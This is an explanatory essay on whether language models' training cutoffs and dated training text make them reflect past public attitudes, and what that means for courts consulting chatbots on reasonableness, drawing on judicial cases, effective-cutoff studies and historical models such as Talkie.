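# Training cutoffs and changing social norms: do language models reflect past majorities?

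## What does it mean to say that language models lag behind the public?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from an enormous body of text collected up to some date. People then use them for months or years while public attitudes keep changing, so a model's picture of what ordinary people think may fall behind. This possibility has practical importance for lawyers because a good deal of law depends on what ordinary people think, and a few judges have begun to ask chatbots questions.

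Suppose a judge in 2021 is deciding a negligence claim. A man with a cough and a slight fever visited his aunt in a care home without a mask, and several residents fell ill. The judge asks a language model whether ordinary people would find the visit reasonable. The model's training text ends in 2019, so nearly everything in it about coughs, masks and visits to relatives predates the Covid-19 pandemic. The model may well answer that the visit was thoughtful, if a little careless. By 2021 many people would have called it reckless, and there may be no sign in the answer that it reflects the older view. Opinion seldom changes that much in two years, but a smaller change would also make the answer misleading, and a judge would find it harder to notice.

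Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus of web pages, books, news and forum threads. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, each roughly a word. In post-training, developers use human or machine feedback and written principles to shape how the model answers, including which opinions it will express. The training cutoff, which developers usually state, is the date after which the main training data contains little or no text. A model's knowledge of a particular subject often stops being current at an earlier date, called the effective cutoff.

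A social norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave or usually do behave. Courts bring such expectations into the law through the reasonable person, an imagined ordinary, careful person against whom they measure conduct or understanding. An English court in 1837 spoke of "a man of ordinary prudence". Negligence is failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. Consent is agreement that the law counts as valid permission, for instance to a sale, a medical treatment or sexual contact.

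Lawyers have disagreed for two centuries about how far any of this is a matter of fact. A descriptive standard depends on what people think or do, and a normative one on what they ought to think or do. Whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer is largely a descriptive question, while negligence and consent mix the two. An out-of-date model does its harm in the descriptive part, where it gives the court a fact about an earlier public instead of the current one.

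### Arbel's argument

The term "democratic lag" comes from Yonathan Arbel, a law professor who generally favours consulting models. In a long article, Arbel reports that models playing ordinary people reproduce several patterns in how lay people judge negligence, consent and contracts, and suggests that courts might one day use them as a kind of dictionary for reasonableness. Arbel discusses the lag in two short paragraphs near the end, among the recommendations for good practice.

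Arbel argues briefly that legal standards of reasonableness evolve, but training data hold the norms of one historical moment, so models reflect "past majorities, not present ones". Arbel asks whether a court judging negligence in 2025 should rely on a model trained before #MeToo or before the pandemic, and compares this difficulty to the one originalists face, who read a constitution by its original meaning. Arbel then turns to safeguards, such as labelling each model with its cutoff.

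The word "majorities" depends on a premise from much earlier in the article. Arbel holds that models have a "majoritarian bent", because predicting the next word favours common patterns over rare ones and post-training on human feedback then pulls answers towards what people in general prefer. This bent qualifies a model to stand in for the reasonable person. The lag follows from the same bent, because a model that favours the common view will favour whatever view was common in its training text.

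Arbel also calls the problem "value drift". An earlier draft qualified the concern by noting that social attitudes rarely change overnight, that developers can retrain their models, and that judges and jurors may themselves be slow to absorb a change. The last point is the strongest, because a court that declines to ask a model trained two years ago often relies instead on a judge whose sense of what is ordinary may be decades old.

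Arbel does not test this argument. The experiments vary the details of a story and check whether models and people shift their judgments in the same direction. They do not compare models with different training cutoffs, or compare one model's answers with surveys taken before and after opinion changed. The two examples also overstate the gap that a court would have faced in 2025. The models in Arbel's own experiments, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were trained on text that extends well past both #MeToo and the first years of the pandemic. If their answers still resemble those of an earlier public, the cutoff alone cannot be the reason. The likelier cause would be the large amount of older writing in their training data.

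### An older worry: value lock-in

Computer scientists raised the problem before lawyers did. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned of "value-lock". Social movements change how people talk about a group or an injustice, but a model trained before the change keeps the older, less inclusive language, and products built on the model spread it further. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up.

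Later in 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues included the idea in a catalogue of risks, *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*, which described how a model can lock in the norms of one community at one moment. In *Mind the Gap*, also from 2021, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues trained models on text up to a given date and tested them on text written afterwards. The models' predictions got worse the further the text was from the training period, and making a model larger did not by itself solve the problem. But the study measured skill at predicting words, and a model can fail to predict a new minister's name without expressing outdated views.

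These papers predate ChatGPT, and one of their premises has weakened because developers now release new models several times a year, although a new release does not always include new pretraining text. Bender and colleagues were also concerned about a different problem from Arbel's. They feared for people whom older language demeans, whether or not most of the public still accepted that language, while Arbel is concerned that a court will misread the majority. These problems can occur separately. Where most people still hold the older view, a model that repeats it harms the minority but reports the majority view correctly.

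### What judges have asked models so far

The best-known judicial experiment with a language model concerned the meaning of "landscaping". In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024), a US federal appeals court, heard a dispute over whether a policy that covered landscaping also covered installing an in-ground trampoline. The court settled the case on another ground. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed, and added a concurrence, a separate opinion without binding force, about how he had tried to work out what the word means. Dictionaries hadn't resolved the question for him, so a clerk asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Its definition included paths, fences and water features as well as plants, and practical as well as decorative purposes, which matched Newsom's own sense of the word.

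He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and got a qualified yes. On reflection, he thought his first question was the proper one. In his view, models are best used to show how people use and understand language, much as a dictionary does, and judges should not ask them to apply a meaning to the facts of a case.

Newsom also discussed the training cutoff, and counted it in the models' favour. A litigant who wanted to plant helpful usages on the internet would be too late, because the training text had already been collected. His example was GPT-4, whose cutoff he gave as September 2021, two years and eight months before his opinion. A delay of that length hardly matters for the meaning of "landscaping". But the text also excludes any real change in what the public thinks after the cutoff, which could matter a good deal for a question about conduct.

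*Ross v. United States* (Shanker, Howard and Deahl, 2025) brought judges' use of chatbots closer to questions of conduct. The defendant had been convicted of animal cruelty in Washington, D.C., after leaving her dog in a parked car for more than an hour, with the windows open a few inches, on a day when the temperature reached 98 degrees Fahrenheit. The majority reversed the conviction, holding that the prosecution could not fill gaps in its evidence by appealing to common knowledge. Judge Deahl dissented, using ChatGPT to support his view that the danger was common knowledge. The majority shared Deahl's own doubt about whether ChatGPT is a good proxy for what people commonly know. It also tried ChatGPT on an earlier case, in which the same court had found too little evidence that a ten-year-old Dodge was worth $1,000. ChatGPT estimated the value at between $3,000 and $5,000, a confident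 answer that did not match what the court accepts as proof.

The University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People* distinguishes the two cases: Newsom wanted to know what a word means to ordinary people, while Deahl wanted to know what ordinary people know. Deahl had compared ChatGPT's answers about two situations. It called the conditions "very harmful" for the dog in the hot car, but for a dog left out in the cold, the facts of an older case, it only listed factors on which harm might depend. Andrew Lim, who wrote the essay, ran the questions again in April 2025. When asked directly, a newer version of ChatGPT agreed that its answers supported Deahl's conclusion about proof beyond reasonable doubt, but Claude answered that neither situation met that standard. On the trampoline, Newsom had received a yes, whereas the newer ChatGPT began by saying that it depended on the context. The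 public had presumably not changed its mind about trampolines in a year, so some differences between older and newer models have nothing to do with public opinion. Anyone looking for a lag has to separate these differences from those that do.

By 2026 the practice had spread less than the debate about it. Colorado Lawyer's overview *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (August 2026) describes two judicial experiments, both by Newsom. In the second, *United States v. Deleon*, the court had to decide whether a man had "physically restrained" a cashier by threatening the cashier at gunpoint, without any physical contact. Newsom asked several models about the phrase, several times each. The wording of the replies varied even within one model, which alarmed him at first. But he found a common core in them and concluded that ordinary speech varies in much the same way. Among the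 good practices the overview draws from his opinions is remembering that meanings change and that the date of the training text may limit the answer. The overview also cites critics who say that models are not yet fit for judges to use, because their answers are inconsistent and nobody has shown that they measure what judges want to know.

None of these judges asked a model whether someone had behaved reasonably. An old model would have done little harm on the questions they did ask, since "landscaping" means roughly what it meant five years ago and heat still harms dogs. But opinion can change on whether a decent owner may leave a dog in a car at all. Newsom's own thinking has moved toward questions of this kind. In a later article with his chief law clerk, Alana Frederick, he distinguishes the "ordinary meaning" of a text from its "ordinary understanding", which includes the unspoken assumptions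 that readers bring to it. These assumptions are close to social norms, and they can become outdated faster than definitions.

Elsewhere, an old attitude could get into a judgment without any judge asking about public opinion. The University of Melbourne essay reports that some Chinese courts give junior judges models that suggest questions for the hearing and draft reasons once the judge has answered yes or no on the disputed issues. Such a draft may contain a view of what a careful person would have done, and the judge may never realize that this is a separate question to decide.

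### The claim in three parts

"Models reflect past majorities" packs together three claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

The first is that a model reflects the attitudes of a particular period, which may be false because a corpus mixes text from many decades and the blend could match the opinions of no single year. Post-training could also override much of what the model learned from the corpus, so that its answers depend more on the developer's choices than on the date of the text. Models trained only on text from before a chosen year offer the clearest test, because their developers know which period the text comes from.

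Next, the period has to be far enough in the past that opinion has since changed. A model that expresses the attitudes of eighteen months ago is still current on most subjects, because opinion on them has not moved. If the people who write online or rate a model's answers hold views that the wider public adopts later, the model will be ahead of the public, and a court that corrects for a lag will make the error worse. To find out whether a model is behind or ahead, researchers have to compare its answers with surveys that asked the same question in different years.

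Finally, the attitudes have to be those of a majority. Arbel expects this because of what is common in the text and what people in general prefer, but neither the people who write most of the internet nor the people whom companies pay to rate answers are a representative sample of the population. A model might very consistently give the views of a minority. Retraining it on newer text would then update its facts without helping a court learn what most people think.

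## How does a training corpus fix the attitudes of a past period?

The democratic lag that Arbel describes in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) can have two causes. Opinion may change after the training cutoff, in which case the training text can't reflect the change. Opinion may also have changed well before the cutoff, but the model may still give the older view because most of its training text on the subject predates the change. Retraining on text up to last month would deal with changes after the cutoff, but it would do much less about the weight of older text, because a few months of new writing add little to decades of it.

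In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which a safety standard changed after a model's training cutoff. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1, whose stated cutoff is December 2023, indirectly whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed any intervention. The European Union had adopted exactly that level as its limit in February 2024. The model answered using older, less protective American limits and did not indicate that its information might be out of date.

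### From dated text to an answer

For years, people have discussed in forum threads, advice columns, news reports and pet-care pages whether a decent owner may leave a dog in a parked car. Developers gather such pages mostly from Common Crawl, an archive that has copied large parts of the web at intervals since 2008. They filter the pages, remove the duplicates they can find, and add books, code and other material. Most pages enter training without a reliable date.

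Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, so if 60% of the sentences that begin a certain way approve of something and 40% condemn it, the model learns to give approval a probability of about 60%. A thread from 2009 counts as much as one from 2024 unless the surrounding words indicate the year. The model's answer to a question that mentions no date therefore tends to reflect a blend of all the years in the corpus.

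A chatbot then has to turn probabilities into an answer, and this step can enlarge an error. Suppose the training text puts approval at 43%. A model that always gives its most likely answer will produce the answer "people disapprove" every time. A judge who repeats the question a hundred times to check the answer may get a hundred identical replies and wrongly conclude that a split public is nearly unanimous.

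### A formula for the lag

Assume for the moment that a model reproduces the balance of views in its text exactly. The share of people who appear to hold a view, going by the model, is its implied share:

*implied share = the sum, over all years, of (share of the text that comes from that year) × (share of that year's text that expresses the view)*

Suppose 70% of the text in a hypothetical two-year corpus comes from a year when 40% of writers approved of a practice, and 30% comes from a year when 60% did. The implied share of writers who approve is 28% plus 18%, or 46%.

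The sum becomes much simpler when opinion moves by the same number of points every year. Text that is three years old then understates present support by three years' worth of change, text that is ten years old by ten years' worth, and the average over the corpus is:

*error = yearly change × average age of the text at the time of use*

When a model is used, the average age of its training text is the average age at the cutoff plus the time since the cutoff.

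In another invented example, support for a view rises by 2 points a year. The training text is 5 years old on average at the cutoff, and a court uses the model 2 years later. The text is then 7 years old on average, so the level of support it reflects is 14 points too low. Of that error, 10 points come from the age of the text at the cutoff and 4 from the time since. A view that a 57% majority now holds therefore appears to be a minority view, with 43% support.

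If opinion changes steadily, the model's output in effect reflects opinion as it stood seven years ago. It misidentifies the majority view only if support crossed 50% during those seven years. At 2 points a year, that means present support is between 50% and 64%. If 80% of people now hold the view, the model's figure is 66%, which is too low but still a majority. The risk is concentrated in questions on which opinion has recently turned, which are probably the ones where a judge would most want outside help.

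A sudden change can distort the implied share more than a steady one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that approval jumps from 40% to 60% one year before the cutoff, and that 15% of the text on the subject comes from that last year. The implied share is 43%, even though the corpus contains a full year of writing from after the jump. Attitudes to visiting a care home with a cough changed in roughly this way in 2020. Very old text distorts the share less than its age suggests. If support rose by 2 points a year to reach 57% now, it would have been zero less than 29 years ago, so a book from 1900 lowers the average no more than a web page from the late 1990s.

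Five years is a realistic average age for the text in a corpus. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024), a report on a pair of European models, lists the 60 web crawls used to train them, dating from 2014 to the end of 2023. Counting each crawl equally, the average one took place about four years before the last. The pages are older than that, because a crawl also copies pages that nobody has updated for years. Larger corpora reach back about as far. Most of the pretraining text described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an American open model, comes from 104 crawls between mid-2013 and late 2024.

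### Measuring the effective cutoff

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and a way to find it. They took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each from every month between April 2016 and April 2023. They measured how well a model predicted each version. The month whose versions a model predicts best is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

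Pythia and other models trained on a corpus called the Pile best predicted versions of Wikipedia from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. The Pile's makers had counted that copy three times to give it extra weight. RedPajama, a later model, best predicted versions from the middle of 2019, even though its corpus included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues searched the RedPajama corpus and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia text dated from before 2023. Most of that older text had come from web crawls. A 2023 crawl contains versions of articles from as far back as 2016, because other websites had copied them and never updated the copies. Developers use software to delete duplicates, but it misses copies that differ by a footnote number or a blank space, so old versions accumulate while the newest version tends to appear once. The developers of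 one corpus excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model they trained on it still had an effective cutoff of around January 2020.

The same test on articles from *The New York Times* showed no such gap. The models predicted articles well up to early 2020, when their web text ended, and worse after that. A news article is published once and not rewritten, so the corpus has no older versions of it. Writing about how people ought to behave is more like the encyclopedia, because new advice restates the norm each year and the older advice stays online.

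*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on about 20,000 questions whose correct answers had changed repeatedly between 2000 and 2023, and compared their replies with the correct answers for each year. Llama 2's training data ended in September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019. Its largest version scored 17.2 out of 100 against the 2022 answers, and 27.4 when the prompt named that year and included five sample questions with answers from it. The model already contained the newer facts but gave older ones by default.

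*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) extended the Wikipedia test to 13 models and again found a gap, with the effective cutoff missing the real one by 2.71 years on average. The gap was six months for the five older models, all trained on the Pile, and about four years for the eight with cutoffs in 2023. In a separate grammar test, the researchers gave each model the opening "In 2021 there", then the same words with other years, and noted the year at which the most likely next verb switched from the past tense to the present or future. That year was within about ten months of the real cutoff on average. A model's verb tenses can therefore be nearly up to date while its encyclopedic knowledge is about four years out of date.

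Two benchmarks test where a model's knowledge of events ends. For one, Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for sudden drops. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 for news from February 2023, nearly two years before its stated cutoff of January 2025, and then to almost zero for news from December 2024. It also declined to answer nearly half the questions about the period between the two drops, so some of the earlier drop may reflect caution rather than missing knowledge. Grok 4's answers stayed good for news up to late 2024, close to its stated cutoff. But when asked for its cutoff, Grok 4 gave a date a year too early, so a judge can't find out how old a model's training text is by asking the model.

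For the models of 2026, stated cutoffs look more trustworthy. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, used 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial events between January 2023 and September 2026 to find the month when each model's accuracy reached its low point. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash this was the stated cutoff month, and for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol it was two to four months later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) had warned that knowledge can run a few months past the official date. Accuracy starts to decline earlier, though. Haiku 5.5's began to slip in October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff, perhaps because the web did not yet contain much text about those months. The loss can be steep once the text runs out. GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 87% of a set of company earnings figures released before its knowledge began to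 fade, and 31% of those released after it had reached its low point.

These measurements show well where a model's training text ends, but they reveal little about how much older text influences its answers. A company reports its earnings for a given quarter once, so no figure from 2015 competes with that report. A model could answer every question about the spring of 2026 correctly and still present 2019 attitudes about what is careless as current.

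### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that a corpus is a single pool of undated opinions. Real models depart from this assumption in several ways, some of which reduce the lag.

Models learn to associate views with dates, because pages about the 1950s describe the attitudes of the 1950s. Models trained only on old text show that a corpus can carry much of a period's outlook. Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama 2 to answer for 2010, which raised its score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original. A judge who asks what people think in 2026 may therefore get a more recent answer than one who names no year, though how much more recent is uncertain. In tests by van Adrichem and colleagues, telling a model that it was a different year changed the year it stated in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7%. Attitudes, which those tests didn't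 cover, might follow either pattern. Naming a year after the training cutoff can't help unless the model also searches the web.

The amount of text on each side of a question is also a poor guide to how many people are on that side. People write much more about conduct while it is in dispute than they do once everybody agrees. The #MeToo movement, for example, produced an enormous amount of writing in a short time, much of it from people who wanted the norm to change. In a case like that, recent text could outweigh older text, and the model could reflect the new attitude before most people hold it.

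A web page can also express attitudes older than its publication date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem (2026)* examined three large web corpora and found that the estimated share of AI-written text rises sharply in the most recent years. A chatbot with an older cutoff may have written a page that went online in 2026, and the next model will learn an older blend of opinion as if it were new. The same analysis found that the content of web text drifts over time, and that the change within one corpus can be about as large as the difference between two corpora.

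Developers train many models in two rounds, the second on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. Van Adrichem and colleagues tracked this process in OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The smaller version's verb tenses pointed to 2021 as the present after the first round and to 2023 after the second, which matched the new text. A comparatively small amount of text late in training can shift a model more than its share of the total would suggest.

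Post-training can also shift the period a model reflects. Before post-training, the OLMo 2 models gave years between 2011 and 2016 when prompted for the current year, and afterwards they consistently gave 2023. Anthropic (2026) reports using substantial post-training to align the behaviour of its current Claude models with the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. On subjects that this training covers, a model's answers may depend more on the developer's decisions than on the age of the corpus. The mix of old text probably still matters a good deal for the many small questions of ordinary care that no developer has thought about.

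The formula is therefore best used to show the direction of the pretraining text's influence and put rough bounds on its size. Developers do not publish how much of their text comes from each year, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the actual figure for a commercial model.

### Cutoffs and service lives in late 2026

The time since the cutoff is easier to establish. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, *Claude Fable 5* and *Model deprecations*, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, with some cutoffs and release dates from Li and colleagues.

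| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Earliest retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2027 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 7 October 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | none announced by OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | none announced by OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2027 |
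| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 15 October 2026 (still in service) |

Most of these models came out three to six months after their cutoffs. Some have more than one stated date. Anthropic considers Haiku 4.5's knowledge reliable up to February 2025, while *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the model's training data. Google states March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but January 2025 for some subjects. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 came out one after another in the spring and early summer of 2026, and all have data that ended in January.

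Developers usually keep a version running for a year or more. Fable 5.2 will be available until at least November 2027, about 17 months after its cutoff. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model as available to Amazon's cloud customers until at least September 2027, more than 16 months after its cutoff. Some versions last much longer. OpenAI will shut down the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Pęzik and colleagues found that this version's knowledge drops off at the end of October 2023, so by its last day it will be more than three years out of date. At the invented rate of 2 points a year, that gap would add over 6 points of error, on top of any from older text.

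Other models are retired quickly enough to hamper research. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December. Arbel used both in his experiments, so anyone repeating them will have to use different models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no retirement date. Llama 2, whose training text stops in September 2022, is still available. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six small open-weight models. Llama 2 had the earliest cutoff and, as expected, gave the most outdated answers.

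## What do models trained only on old text show?

Researchers train historical language models from scratch, using only text written before a chosen date. They can therefore trace an old-fashioned answer to old text, which is hard to do with a commercial model because the mix of dates in its training text is unknown. If a historical model expresses its period's attitudes when someone asks about conduct, then a model can learn those attitudes from text alone, and the first part of Arbel's claim is at least possible.

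Most of the researchers had other purposes, such as studying the past without hindsight. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain why they did not simply tell an ordinary model to ignore later events. They argue that no prompt can fully remove hindsight from a model trained on modern text, just as a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the Second World War.

### How researchers build a historical model

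Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B at the University of Zurich. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM. In the table below, parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
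| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several versions, from 1913 to 1946 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | end of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |

Even Talkie's corpus is less than a fiftieth the size of Llama 3's. Talkie was trained on English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and the rest includes parliamentary debates and trial records from the Old Bailey in London.

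Later material is hard to keep out because old books carry library stamps, and later editors add introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that the most accurate modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. Dates in library catalogues can also mislead. TypewriterLM learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the catalogue dated some journals by the year they began, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter. Talkie picked up a little information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. According to an online exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), the Ranke-4B team drops documents of doubtful date, uses the latest date where several are possible, and checks during training that the model is not learning later facts.

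Luo and colleagues tested for leaks of later information by asking the models about 1,744 historical events. For events before their cutoffs, Talkie gave a correct account with the right year 34.5% of the time, and TypewriterLM 6.2%. For events after the cutoff, no model exceeded 0.1%, or 0.9% when the year was not required. Few later facts leaked, though the low scores for earlier events also show how weak these models are. Luo and colleagues add that the test would miss leaked social values, which researchers can find only by eliciting particular answers and judging them.

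Post-training creates a further problem because the example conversations usually come from present-day people or models. For Talkie, Levine and colleagues instead took questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used a current Claude model to score Talkie's replies, which they acknowledge inevitably made its behaviour somewhat anachronistic. An earlier version started answering in the numbered lists typical of modern websites. Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM, whose example answers could use only words from the pre-1913 passage each answer was based on, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

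### The attitudes these models express

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *Time Machine Experiments*. They turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences, on subjects including married women's paid work, women in high political office, contraception, the death penalty and same-sex relations. Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed every sentence 25 times, giving a verdict and a reason. For each sentence, the researchers chose one completion to represent each model, usually from the model's most frequent side.

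The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve issues. Talkie said the death penalty for murder was justifiable because such a dreadful crime "cannot be too severely punished", and that striking or spanking a misbehaving child was justifiable because it "prevents him from doing worse". It described marriage between people of different races as unsuccessful, saying that racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". Claude's part in the post-training cannot easily explain these answers, since a modern judge would have pushed them in the opposite direction.

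The ten-out-of-twelve result overstates how much the models differ in general, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested moral subjects, some of them by looking for survey questions on which opinion had moved most. A single completion also makes both models look more decisive than they were. Talkie's samples included answers on both sides for euthanasia and for physical punishment of children. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 early samples, so the researchers restricted it to two options.

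Models trained on old text in other languages also reproduce old attitudes, though the evidence is thinner. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that its classical Chinese model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918. When a prompt named "the Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Given a neutral opening in the style of a news report, a larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These are single samples, but they suggest that an old attitude can go unnoticed until a question names the subject, as a court's question about conduct would.

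### How a conversation with Talkie changed people's view of the past

Yakura and colleagues then tested whether talking to Talkie changes what people believe about the past. People tend to think earlier generations were more moral, but repeated surveys give little support for a decline. The researchers recruited 240 adults in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants talked with their model, predicted how it would complete four of the twelve sentences, and talked with it again. Before and after the conversations, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

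Before the conversations, both groups rated people of 100 years ago above people today, by 0.80 points in the Talkie group and 0.61 in the GPT-5.5 group. Afterward, the Talkie group's rating of people of 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while its rating of people today barely changed, so the gap disappeared. In the GPT-5.5 group, the rating of the past fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The change in the gap was 0.79 points larger in the Talkie group, a moderate effect.

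Yakura and colleagues warn that they compared two models and did not measure what would happen if a participant met a person from 1930. The models also differ in size, style and ability, and participants knew that Talkie was historical. Many asked it about race, women's rights and homosexuality, where they expected the past to look worst. The answers may have affected their ratings of kindness and honesty. The second ratings came minutes after the conversation, so the change may not last. A closer comparison would use the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues trained, which has the same design and training budget as Talkie but learned from recent web pages.

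In sessions that typically lasted 22 minutes, a model changed what participants believed about a real public. A judge might be harder to persuade because a judge has lived among the people whose views are in question, while none of the participants could remember 1930. But a judge who consults an ordinary model doesn't get the warning that participants received about the age of its text.

### Can a current model answer for another date?

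A lag would be easy to correct if a current model could write as if from any year on request. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested the simplest version of this in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They prompted GPT-4o with passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, along with the date, and instructions to continue in the same style. A program they had trained to estimate when texts were written assigned the continuations a wide range of dates, peaking in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty sample passages instead of one did not help. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 matched the period much better, although its writing was less coherent.

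Further training on a few hundred period passages also brought a smaller version of GPT-4o close to the period's style, but it did not fully convince expert readers. When they saw four answers to the same question, they correctly picked the one from a real book 56% of the time. They mistook the retrained model's answer for the original 30% of the time, and GPT-4o's answer 10% of the time.

Current models do much better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. GPT-6 Astra's prose usually looks as if it was written within about four years of the requested year. On questions that ask for a passage or a line of dialogue to suit the context, GPT-4o scored 26, while GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 71. Genuine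 period answers average 90. GPT-5.4 scored 6 to 14 points lower when the researchers paired the questions with the wrong contexts.

Models still tend to caricature a period by exaggerating how it differs from present norms. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women are implausibly pious. A judge who asked a model how people saw some conduct ten years ago might therefore get an answer that overstates the contrast with today.

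A convincing answer is also little evidence of how common a view was. To study that, researchers need the probability a model assigns to each of several answers. Talkie did best on this measure among the models that Underwood and colleagues tested. When they compared a genuine missing phrase or sentence with false ones, Talkie assigned the genuine one the highest probability 39.5% of the time, against 18.2% for its modern counterpart. Some of this advantage comes from old-fashioned wording, and no model scored well enough to be used as a measurement tool.

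Telling a model to answer as of another date therefore changes the answer, sometimes a great deal, but does not by itself produce the views of that date. The result is a present-day model's impression of the period. Adding "as of 2026" to a question may likewise not correct a lag, although all these tests concern the distant past, and a model may handle a recent year better.

### Archives and populations

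Thierry Poibeau's *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that historical models capture the structure of surviving texts rather than simulate past minds or populations. The selection of texts depends on who could read and write, which genres people published, and what libraries kept. Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, discourse and populations.

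If a model trained on text up to 1930 calls married women's paid work improper, that is some evidence for a textual claim, that the surviving documents tend to condemn such work. A claim about discourse, that people condemned it in the public debate of the time, also requires evidence that the surviving documents represent what people were then writing and saying. A claim about the population, that most people disapproved, requires evidence about those who never published anything.

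The corpora support the objection. TypewriterLM learned mostly from one university's books, and Luo and colleagues describe the result as "one possible 1913 worldview". Chronologic has the same weakness, because its correct answers come from published writing and so lean towards the experience of elites. A better score on it would not show that a model represents the views of ordinary people in 1850.

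Only one of these comparisons sets a model against the opinions of a population, and it is a weak one. Eight of the twelve sentences that Yakura and colleagues used came from Gallup polls. Talkie matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of the eight, when four matches would be expected by chance. Those polls date from 1936 to 1969, so the three mismatches could mean that public opinion had changed since 1930 or that Talkie's sources were never typical of it. Nobody can tell which, because Gallup began polling only in 1935.

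Arbel's claim is about past majorities, so it belongs at the top of the ladder. Historical models give good evidence that a corpus can transmit the attitudes of a period's writers, but very little evidence that it transmits those of a majority. Writers' attitudes still differ from the public's today, but surveys can now measure the difference.

### What carries over to ordinary models

Historical models are an extreme case because they learn from almost nothing written in roughly the last century. The training data of an ordinary model such as GPT-5.5 almost certainly includes many books from before 1930, yet GPT-5.5 disagreed with Talkie on most of the twelve sentences. Old text does not necessarily determine a model's answers once the model has also learned from newer text and gone through post-training. For a model with a cutoff a few months ago, any lag is probably some percentage points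 on questions where opinion is moving. A comparison between 1930 and the present is too coarse to detect a lag of that size.

The historical models give reason to be cautious about stated cutoffs. TypewriterLM has a cutoff of 1913, but most of its text dates from between 1800 and 1900, so it may reflect the views of a considerably earlier period. Most text in ordinary corpora is also older than the cutoff, though by years rather than decades.

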